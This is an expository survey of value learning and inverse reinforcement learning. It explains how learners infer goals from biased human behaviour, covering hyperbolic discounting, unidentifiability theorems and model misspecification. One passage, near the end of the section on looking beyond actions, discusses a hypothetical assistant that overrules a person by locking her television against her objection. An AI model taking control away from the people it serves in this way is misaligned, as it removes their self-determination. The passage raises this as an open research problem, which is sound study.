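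A program may pass every test and still contain code smells, which are flaws such as needless complexity or copied passages that make it harder to maintain. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which smells in the training code seemed to carry over into small models, although the experiment's researchers did not test the link statistically. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites an analysis of thousands of GitHub projects in which smells were the most common problem in AI-written changes, and a substantial share of the problems remained in the latest version.

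A check based on the yielding test by Yoldas and colleagues could catch even a prejudice that all the judges share. It only requires people to agree that a pedestrian's religion should not affect whether the car stops, without judging whether it should stop in any particular scene. A developer could penalize the model for deciding differently in two scenes that differ only in the pedestrian's religion, or delete such details before the model decides. Deletion would have had something to remove in this study, because the model that described the street scenes mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked to. But people still have to choose which details should make no difference, and that is harder for some details than for religion, since a driver probably should wait longer for someone who is blind.

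## Working out what an inconsistent person wants

Rankings, tests and human judges all supply information about quality that the demonstrations lack. Inverse reinforcement learning can reduce the need for this information. If a learner can work out what someone was trying to do, it can pursue that goal without copying the mistakes. But it has to distinguish mistakes from actions that serve the goal, which is hard when the mistakes are systematic. Procrastination is a good test case because people who put things off tend to do it repeatedly.

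### Preferences that reverse

People usually give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it. In hyperbolic discounting, a common model of this in psychology and economics, the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A simple version is

value = reward / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose a student can spend an evening relaxing, which is worth 5 immediately, or working on an essay, which is worth 8 the next day. She discounts each reward by dividing it by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Ten days before the evening, relaxing is worth 5/11 = 0.45 and working is worth 8/12 = 0.67, so she plans to work. She still plans to work the day before, when the values are 2.5 and 2.67. On the evening itself, relaxing is worth 5 and working is worth 8/2 = 4, so she relaxes.

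Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for every day of delay. Delaying two rewards by ten more days therefore reduces the value of both by the same factor, so the preference between them doesn't change. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an old proof that only exponential discounting never leads to preference reversals, and extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

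Suppose a learner that assumes consistent preferences observes the student for ten evenings, and she relaxes on nine. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, the best-fitting estimate is that relaxing is worth log 9, or about 2.2, units more to her than working. Working is actually worth 3 units more than relaxing. Observing more evenings makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

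The learner might also see her make plans for ten later evenings and choose work every time. It then has 11 choices of work and 9 of relaxing, so it infers that she hardly cares either way and predicts that she will work 55% of the time. Yet she is very predictable once you know whether she is choosing for tonight or for next week. Allowing for ordinary impatience does not solve this. A daily discount factor below 5/8 would explain why she relaxes tonight, but it would also imply that she chooses to relax when planning ten days ahead.

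Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never, since waiting makes the task no easier and the result slightly less valuable. After six days, a learner that assumed Alice's choices were noisy but consistent assigned a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her. When she wrote it, the learner's estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because its model could account for the whole sequence only as randomness. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

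Hyperbolic discounting can delay even very worthwhile work. Suppose writing the paper gives Alice a utility of −1 on the day she writes it and 10 four days later. Writing it today is worth −1 + 10/5 = 1, but writing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 10/6 = 1.17. So Alice puts it off until tomorrow, and makes the same comparison every day until the deadline, when the only alternative is not to write it at all.

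### Inferring the bias along with the goal

If the learner knows what kinds of mistakes people make, it can try to infer the mistakes and the goals together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for a person walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. The grid has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each place gives some enjoyment on arrival and some a step later, so a donut can be tempting at first and disappointing afterward.

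For example, suppose a donut is worth 5 on arrival and −3 one step later, while the cafe is worth 2 on arrival and 4 one step later. The cafe is better overall, with a total of 6 against 2. The shortest route to the cafe passes a donut store after six steps and reaches the cafe after nine. If the person divides each value by one plus the number of steps until it arrives, the donut is worth 5/7 − 3/8 = 0.34 at the start and the cafe 2/10 + 4/11 = 0.56, so the person sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 5 − 3/2 = 3.5 and the cafe 2/4 + 4/5 = 1.3.

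The person's route depends on whether they expect their preferences to change. Evans and colleagues call a person who doesn't expect this naive. A naive person takes the short route past the donut store and ends up eating a donut. A sophisticated person knows they would give in, so they take a longer route that avoids the store.

The learner considers many possible people. Each is a combination of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, a strength of discounting (possibly none), naivety or sophistication, and a level of randomness. For each combination, a program simulates how such a person would plan, and so calculates how probable the observed walk is. Bayes' rule then gives

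P(person | walk) ∝ P(walk | person) × P(person)

When someone heads for the cafe and ends up with a donut, the learner infers that they are either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, they must like the cafe more than donuts, since they would otherwise have gone to the closer donut shop. But they can't like it so much more that the donut wouldn't tempt them. The walk is therefore evidence about their tastes and biases together, though it doesn't settle either.

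The same calculation can account for false beliefs. The longer route to the cafe also passes the noodle shop. If the noodle shop is closed, the person may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, then settled for the cafe. A learner that assumed everyone knew the opening hours would miss this explanation. In a similar example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

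Evans and colleagues compared the learner's conclusions with people's. In one test, the learner and 50 participants saw the same person make three trips, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe by the longer route. The learner gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought so too. A version of the learner that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the trip to the cafe as noise.

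The 54% is too close to an even split to establish a majority. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, and 50 yes-or-no answers would normally have a margin of about 14. The result is still informative because about half the people did not go by the number of trips, which favored donuts by two to one.

Another test gives better evidence that people think about temptation. The researchers told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the donut and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the detour. Without this background, people more often suggested false beliefs or a preference for one branch over the other. The learner also rated temptation lower then, because temptation explains the walks only if the walker's tastes fall in a narrow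 range.

These experiments use human judgment as the standard, so they show that the learner reasons somewhat like people do, but not that the learner or those people are right about what a real person wants. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for future work.

### When a known bias still leaves doubt

A learner may be unable to infer what someone wants even when it has an exact model of how they discount the future. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits another step after that have a reward of 30. On the day of purchase, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive person, who doesn't foresee this change, buys the membership but goes home without exercising.

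A second person gets 1 unit of enjoyment from buying a membership, loses 1 unit by exercising and gets no later benefit from it. Like the first person, they value the purchase at 1 and the exercise at −1, so they also buy the membership and go home. If both people's choices are noisy, they make the same errors equally often. No amount of data from this situation can tell them apart, but the first person would benefit from help getting to the gym and the second would not.

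Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, any reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behavior in someone who discounts hyperbolically but a different best course of action for someone who discounts exponentially.

Observing people in new situations can help resolve this kind of ambiguity. Suppose that on the day they buy the membership, both people could make a binding appointment to exercise. The appointment would then be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the first person and −1/2 to the second, so only the first would tend to make it. The researchers' theorems concern one environment at a time, so they don't rule out learning more from a new one.

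What a learner can infer also depends on how it models people who are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of films before settling on thrillers. One of the two assumptions they compare is only that such a person's average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero over time. Under this assumption, a learner can find the best option simply by predicting that it is whatever the person chose last. But no method can reliably find out how much better that option is, because someone who always ends up watching thrillers may like them slightly or vastly more than comedies.

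The other assumption is that the person gradually becomes noisily rational, with a known β. The learner can then work out the size of a preference from how often the person makes each choice. If β = 1 and someone keeps choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, the learner infers that they value thrillers one unit more. This stronger assumption lets the learner infer more from the same choices, but only if it is true. If the person likes both equally and watches comedies when a friend visits, the formula still gives a one-unit preference that the person doesn't have.

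### Any goal can explain any behavior

All of these methods start from a particular account of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a learner could discover that account from behavior as well. They describe a person as a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. If π is the person's policy, then

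p(R) = π

The learner knows the policy π and has to find the planner p and the reward function R, which is like having to find two numbers given only that their product is 12. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every reward function, some planner produces the observed behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. The student who puts off her essay might therefore want to become an astronaut, if her planner makes her spend her evenings on the sofa whatever she wants.

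Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple. They appear below next to the explanation most people would give.

| Explanation | How the student chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Plans ahead, but gives too much weight to immediate comfort | A finished essay and some rest |
| Fully rational | Always takes the action with the highest reward | To do exactly what she does at every moment |
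| Indifferent | Follows a fixed script, whatever her goals are | Nothing |
| Anti-rational | Always takes the action with the lowest reward | To do anything except what she does |

In the fully rational pair, the reward function gives 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. The anti-rational pair reverses both the reward and the planner, which cancels out and leaves her actions the same. All four explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, but how an assistant should act depends heavily on which one is true. It should leave her alone if she is fully rational and stop her from doing what she is about to do if she is anti-rational.

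This is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described, in which many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. If the person is known to act optimally, watching them in enough different environments can remove most of that ambiguity. But no further observation can rule out a planner that already fits what the student would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

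### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A natural measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the theory, with each additional bit halving the theory's initial probability. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that this rule doesn't select the sensible pair.

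A program that contains a planner and a reward function can also produce the behavior by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The three strange pairs come very close to this minimum. The indifferent pair uses the program for the behavior as its planner and adds a reward of zero. The fully rational pair adds two lines to that program, one that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the program outputs and another that picks the action with the highest reward.

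The sensible pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The sensible pair has to count this as a bias, give its size, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this takes only 20 extra bits, the rule starts with odds of about a million to one against the sensible pair.

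This step is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Human behavior is very complicated, so even a long sensible pair could be the shortest way to produce it. If the student's brain pursues a goal with imperfect planning, the shortest program for her behavior may contain the sensible pair. In that case, the strange pairs would have to contain it too, and would be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much, since a "law of nature" that lists every event in history would also fit all of a physicist's data.

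I don't think this objection rescues the rule, for a reason that does not depend on the conjecture.

Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns any pair, including the sensible one, into another pair that predicts the same behaviour. In the student's case, the other pair describes someone who wants the essay to stay unfinished and is consistently bad at getting what she wants. Adding two minus signs hardly changes the length of a program, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from the exact opposite.

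Staying uncertain between the twins doesn't help either. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a survey of approaches to this problem, points out that an AI system that is uncertain about someone's goals still maximizes the average of the possible goals. If the twins are equally likely, their rewards average to zero, and the assistant has no reason to prefer any action over another.

Changing the measure of simplicity has not solved the problem so far. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the strange pairs remain simple even if running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude the three extreme pairs but still allow mixtures of them, such as a student who is indifferent on weekdays and fully rational at weekends.

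### Unlimited data does not help

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, but argues that it is still wide open.

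The table already predicts the person perfectly, so it can't be improved in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate. A learner that follows the table will do exactly what the person does. To do better, it has to decide which parts of the behavior to discard as mistakes. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." No amount of data can provide that model, because the learner predicts equally well whether or not it labels an action as a mistake.

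The comparison with physics also fails here. A physicist who knew the result of every possible experiment would have very little left to find out, but someone who knew what the student would do in every possible situation would still have to decide whether to help her work or help her relax.

The chess models that outplayed their teachers also relied on an implicit error model. They chose the most common move, which treats rare moves as mistakes. This works when errors are spread across many different moves. For the student who relaxes on nine evenings out of ten, the same rule would discard the one evening when she worked.

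With imperfect data, a wrong goal can be even harder to notice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys the work will correctly predict what they do on 99% of the days. A learner that infers the right goal but has a slightly wrong model of how the person pursues it could easily score lower, so selecting for accuracy would favor the wrong goal.

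Christiano also doubts that anyone can simply write down the right error model. Current models mostly add random noise to rational choice, but human decisions come from many interacting, evolved processes. Describing all the ways people depart from rationality may be as hard as fully describing their behavior. The most principled answer to what the brain optimizes might be reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they ask for help. Cognitive science might even show that the question has no well-defined answer.

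He accepts that simple error models work in narrow areas where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He is concerned about tasks such as designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread widely and an AI system might have to make better decisions than any available expert.

### What people assume about each other

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting reasonably. An AI system with the same assumptions could rule out the strange pairs.

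*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence that people allow for each other's mistakes. The researchers showed people animations of a figure trying to reach one of three gems in a maze, where each key opens only one door. In one animation, two doors block the red gem, and the figure uses a key on the first and gets stuck at the second. As soon as the figure opened the first door, the 18 people whose answers were analyzed recognized that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would fail. A model that assumed the figure was noisily rational instead assigned more probability to the yellow gem, the only one the figure could still reach without a key.

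The researchers' model plans only a few steps ahead and ignores doors when it estimates distances. Over 16 animations, its judgments correlated with people's at 0.87, higher than the noisily rational model's. It did slightly worse than models with only random errors when the figure just took a few wrong steps. The researchers tuned every model to match the human answers, which makes the correlations look better, but their model still did better than the others under most settings. Its task was also easier than that of the student's assistant, because the figure wanted one of three gems and the researchers had decided which one.

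The theorem's main point still holds under this reply, because the assumptions have to come from people, and people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also change what people say about their own values.

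The student's case also needs a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues treat the total reward, without discounting, as what a person really prefers. This favors the plan she makes ten days ahead, and most people would probably agree when the choice is between an essay and an evening on the sofa. But if someone plans ten days ahead to spend every evening at the office and then goes to dinner with friends instead, the same reversal could mean that the plan was the mistake.

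Some methods try to assume less. One, described in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, learns people's biases and goals at the same time, assuming only that people are not too far from noisily rational. Without an assumption like this, the method would probably infer the opposite of what people want. Assuming that people mostly pursue their goals seems very safe, but it rules out only the worst explanations of their behavior, so it doesn't determine how much of the student's relaxing is a mistake.

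### Looking beyond actions

Another reply is to use more than actions, most simply by asking the student, who would probably say that she wants to finish the essay. But in the formal problem, speaking is also behavior, and Christiano's table already contains her answer to every possible question. Her answer helps only if the learner assumes that what people say about their goals is mostly true. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that words and actions mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they don't. Those rules matter most for a procrastinator, because her words and actions disagree nearly every evening and she might be sincere or might be saying what a good student is supposed to say.

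The learner could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, which means she matches his bet. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he would probably win.

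If Alice were a computer program, reading the code could show whether she wants to win or lose. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. A record of her action in this hand does not contain this information. But this reading of the code depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables. Researchers would have to decide which brain activity represents a goal, which represents a belief and which is only a passing urge. Brain data could inform that decision, but they would still need an assumption about what makes something a goal.

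A learner with a convincing model of someone's mistakes also has a reason to overrule that person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. In the student's example, an assistant that locked the television would gain her 3 units every evening. She might agree to this ten days in advance but object on the evening itself. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination, so it gives her objection no weight of its own.

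## How a wrong model of the human distorts the inferred goal

Any model of how people choose will be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that recorded human behavior differs detectably from data that the standard models generate. Misspecification is a mismatch between how a model assumes people choose and how they actually choose. It can be harmless, but it can also lead the learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

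### Wrong about the size or wrong about the order

Suppose someone picks A over B 88% of the time. Under the noisily rational model, β times the difference in value equals log(88/12), which is about 2. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that A is worth 2 units more than B, and one that assumes β = 2 infers 1 unit. At least one is wrong about the size of the preference, but both correctly infer that the person prefers A.

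Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the person is noisily rational and the learner is wrong only about the rationality parameter β, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies in the right order.

This holds only if β is the same in every situation. Suppose someone chooses films carefully, with β = 2, and lunches carelessly, with β = 0.5. They value their favorite kind of film 1 unit above the alternative and their favorite lunch 2 units above the alternative. They pick the better film 88% of the time and the better lunch 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers a difference of 2 for films and 1 for lunches. It correctly infers which film and which lunch the person prefers, but if it can provide only one, it will provide the film, which matters less to them.

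With other mistakes, the learner gets even the simple choices wrong, as it did with the student who put off her essay. Suppose a tourist plans only four streets ahead. A kiosk worth 2 units is three streets away and a market worth 5 is six streets away. The tourist doesn't consider the market and ends up at the kiosk on eight days out of ten. A learner that assumes the tourist is far-sighted but noisy, with β = 1, infers that the kiosk is worth log 4, or about 1.4, units more than the market, when it is actually worth 3 less. A robot taxi that relied on this estimate would take the tourist to the kiosk even though it could reach the market just as easily.

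### When it would be better not to watch

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the harm such mistakes do. They simulated people, because an experimenter can't choose a real person's biases or look up their true reward function. A rational planner adds an action's immediate reward to the discounted value of what follows, weighted by how likely each outcome is. It then takes the action with the highest total. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time. Some simulated people chose with random noise, overestimated the chance of good outcomes or misjudged how random the world is. Others felt losses more strongly than gains, cared only about the best moment of an experience, or gave too little weight to the future.

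The researchers put these people in 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behavior and had to infer which of 64 reward functions was the true one. Its score was the log loss, −log of the probability it gave to the true reward function, averaged over many trials. Lower is better, and spreading the probability evenly over all 64 gives log 64, or 4.16.

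The learner's loss rose when it treated biased people as noisily rational, and this increase was much larger than the differences in loss between correctly modeled biases. The loss could even be higher than if the learner had ignored the behavior altogether.

In the tourist's case, suppose the learner starts by giving a probability of 50% each to the market being better by 2 units and the kiosk being better by 2 units. With β = 1, each visit to the kiosk multiplies the odds in favor of the kiosk by e², or about 7.4, and each visit to the market divides them by the same amount. After eight visits to the kiosk and two to the market, the odds are e¹², or about 163,000 to 1, in favor of the kiosk, which is the wrong answer. A learner that had never seen the tourist would still give the right answer a probability of 50%.

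The model of the bias does not have to be exact. Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Modeling people as short-sighted also helped even with the wrong formula, such as steep discounting instead of a fixed number of planning steps.

### Biases that reveal what someone wants

A biased person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's if the learner knows the bias. A rational person always picks A over B, whether they prefer it slightly or strongly, but a noisily rational person mistakenly picks B more often when the preference is slight, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strong the preference is.

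Other biases can help in a similar way. In one of the simulations by Chan and colleagues, a person walks on slippery ice near a hole. In certain places, a rational walker moves away from the hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer which one is larger.

In the random environments, seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which 30 steps of biased behavior were more informative than 30 steps of rational behavior. The exception was feeling losses and gains unevenly. But this comparison uses the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse, so it does not show that biased people are easier to understand on average.

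The researchers also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. The last column of the table converts the log loss into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The learner found out almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, since guessing among the four reward functions would also give 25%. That driver merged in much the same way under all four. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. The figures are what one would expect if the three-step driver did this under two of the four reward functions and the five-step driver did it under one.

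Not knowing the reward function did little harm on this road. A second inference method used the far-sighted driver's behavior to infer a reward function with a similarity of only 0.35 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Driving according to that function still earned 86% of the possible reward. The error would matter more on a road where the four reward functions required different driving.

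Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be more informative to robots if they learned to act short-sightedly when demonstrating. This would work only if the robot had a precise model of their short-sightedness. The same recordings would be dangerous for behavior cloning, because a car trained to copy them would leave the road.

### Whether a small error stays small

No model of people will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that it does under certain conditions, but may not in the worst case. They describe the reward function by one or more numbers, θ. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(real probability / assumed probability) over the actions the person takes, which is zero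 for an exact model.

The worst case applies to any environment with continuous actions. For any set of recorded actions and any divergence above zero, however small, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who stays within that divergence of the assumed model in every situation, yet causes the learner's squared error in θ to be more than half of the largest possible. They call this error arbitrarily large, although the range of θ limits it.

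In one example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and θ describes their preference, from low numbers (θ near 0) to high numbers (θ near 1). This person has a θ near 0 but is also irrationally fond of a tiny interval next to 1, where every point is a billion times as attractive as the learner's model assumes. If the learner sees only one choice, and that choice lies in the interval, the learner concludes that the person strongly prefers high numbers.

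The example also shows why this rarely matters. If the interval covers a trillionth of the range, the person picks a point in it less than once in a thousand choices. The bias hardly shows in their overall behavior, but it also misleads the learner only if the few choices the learner sees fall in the interval.

Under stricter conditions, the researchers prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

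The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves downward as θ changes. It has to be above zero for both the real person and the assumed model. Roughly, once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. But the condition can fail even in a grid of nine squares, such as one Hong and colleagues describe, where moving up from the center is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

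The bound is on the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Their experiments mostly support the optimistic result. In three small grids, simulated people could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. As their discount rate or their beliefs about slipping moved away from the learner's model, the learner's estimate of the goal's value gradually became less accurate. The researchers also recorded ten people, including members of their own lab, playing the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's error fell steadily as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect play to the way they actually played. But the learner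 had to infer only one number in each test, which leaves few ways to confuse one goal with another.

### Why a slightly wrong discount rate matters

Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they use a stricter standard. The inferred reward function must rank policies as the true one does. Suppose one reward function gives 0.01 for going right and −0.01 for going left, and another gives the reverse. These rewards are almost the same, but they make opposite actions best. A noisily rational person with β = 1 would go right 50.5% of the time under the first and 49.5% under the second, so a tiny error in measuring their behavior could reverse the inferred goal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they prove that this problem remains even if all reward functions must have the same overall size.

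Their 2023 theorems state exactly which errors the two standard models tolerate:

| The learner assumes that the person is | Errors it tolerates when it only needs the best policy | Errors it tolerates when it needs to rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and it can't rank all policies even if the assumption is true |
| Noisily rational | Any, as long as the best actions are the most frequent | Only a wrong β |

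In symbols, the condition for finding the best policy with the noisily rational model is that in every situation s,

argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q(s, a)

where π(a | s) is the real probability of action a, Q(s, a) is its value, and argmax picks out the action or actions with the highest number. The theorem also requires every action to have some chance of happening. The condition allows for a lot of human error. People may make serious mistakes as often as trivial ones, or be careful in some situations and careless in others. The person choosing films and lunches meets it, so the learner finds the better film and the better lunch but can't tell which matters more. The tourist does not meet it, because they usually go to the worse place.

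If the learner's discount rate differs at all from the person's, neither model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. Skalse and Abate measure this distance on a scale from 0, where the two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

Suppose two people both discount the future by a factor of 0.9 a year. One is offered a gift of $1. The other is offered a loan of $91, with $100 due a year later, which is worth 91 − 0.9 × 100 = $1 to them. If both are noisily rational, they accept their offers equally often, so a learner given only their choices can't distinguish the two reward functions.

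With the right discount factor, this confusion is harmless because both reward functions rank every plan the same way. But if the learner assumes a factor of 0.95, the gift is still worth $1 while the loan is worth 91 − 95 = −$4. The learner might recommend the loan because it treats the borrower's choice like accepting a gift, even though the loan is a bad deal by its own calculation.

A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the loan is larger. If the borrower's factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.901, borrowing $1,801 and repaying $2,000 at the next step is worth $1 to the borrower but −$1 by the learner's calculation. In general, adding γx to the reward at one step and subtracting x at the next doesn't change the value for someone with discount factor γ, but changes it by (γ − γ′)x for someone with a different factor γ′. Increasing x can make this change as large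 as you like.

Wrong beliefs about how the world works cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where someone who steps right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each outcome. Another might give −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If steps to the left have the same values with the signs reversed, both reward functions produce the same behavior on the slippery grid. On ground that isn't slippery, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. A learner that doesn't know the grid was slippery can't tell which of these opposite goals the person has.

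These theorems show what a learner can't guarantee, but the failures may be rare in practice. The theorems allow the true reward function to be almost anything, including one that treats a loan as a gift. A financial adviser already knows that borrowers have to repay loans, which prevents this confusion. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true one is not among them.

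The guarantee from Hong and colleagues does not settle the disagreement either, because it is too loose to be informative about far-sighted people. When the discount factor is wrong, their upper bound on the divergence is proportional to |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)), which becomes very large as the factors approach 1. In a grid with five actions and rewards up to 3, factors of 0.98 and 0.97 give a bound of 500, although a divergence of 1 is already a bad mismatch. Their experiments are better evidence that ordinary mistakes do limited damage.

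### Demonstrators who are trying to teach

People may also behave differently if they know that a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If both the grass and the pavement are allowed, a person who is just going somewhere takes each equally often, while a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

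Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that walking on the grass is allowed, and then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is just going somewhere, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walk for a lesson can therefore become certain of something false after seeing it once. Failing to recognize a real lesson only leaves the robot less certain than it could be.

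Milli and Dragan prove that expecting a lesson from someone who isn't teaching is never better than failing to recognize a lesson. Let U(person, robot) be how well the two do together. Then

U(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaching, expects no teaching) ≥ U(not teaching, expects no teaching) ≥ U(not teaching, expects teaching)

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because, by the proof's definition, people are teaching only if their behavior helps a robot that expects no teaching at least as much as their normal behavior would.

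To test this on real behavior, the researchers used recordings of 60 people crossing a grid toward a goal. The grid had tiles of three colors, and each color could be safe or deduct points. Some people played only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would get a bonus for that person's points. The second group was more likely to visit several safe colors and to walk over safe tiles repeatedly.

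The robot that expected no teaching did better with both groups. This contradicts the first step of the ranking, which requires people to teach in the way the robot expects. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people differed in how much they taught, and this variation worsens the inferences of a robot that relies on teaching more than those of one that doesn't. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They also found that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still lead to worse conclusions about their goals, as Steinhardt and Evans had warned.

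### Options the person never considered

The learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. The noisily rational formula divides by a sum over all available actions, so someone has to list them. Suppose a traveler books a flight with a long stopover because the website they used did not show a direct flight that cost the same. A learner that includes the direct flight in its list will infer that the traveler likes stopovers.

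This mistake, called choice-set misspecification, is sometimes harmless. If the missing flight left at four in the morning and the traveler would have rejected it anyway, the learner still correctly infers that they prefer the flight they booked. A different problem arises when the learner's list of options is too short. If the list leaves out a building's elevator, the learner can't infer that someone who takes the stairs prefers them. Skalse and Abate cite research by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong list can have catastrophic consequences.

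One possible fix is to stop assuming that people compare every available option. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose someone looking for an apartment rejects two and takes the third. A learner that assumes satisficing would infer that the third met their standard and the first two did not, but would infer nothing about apartments they never saw.

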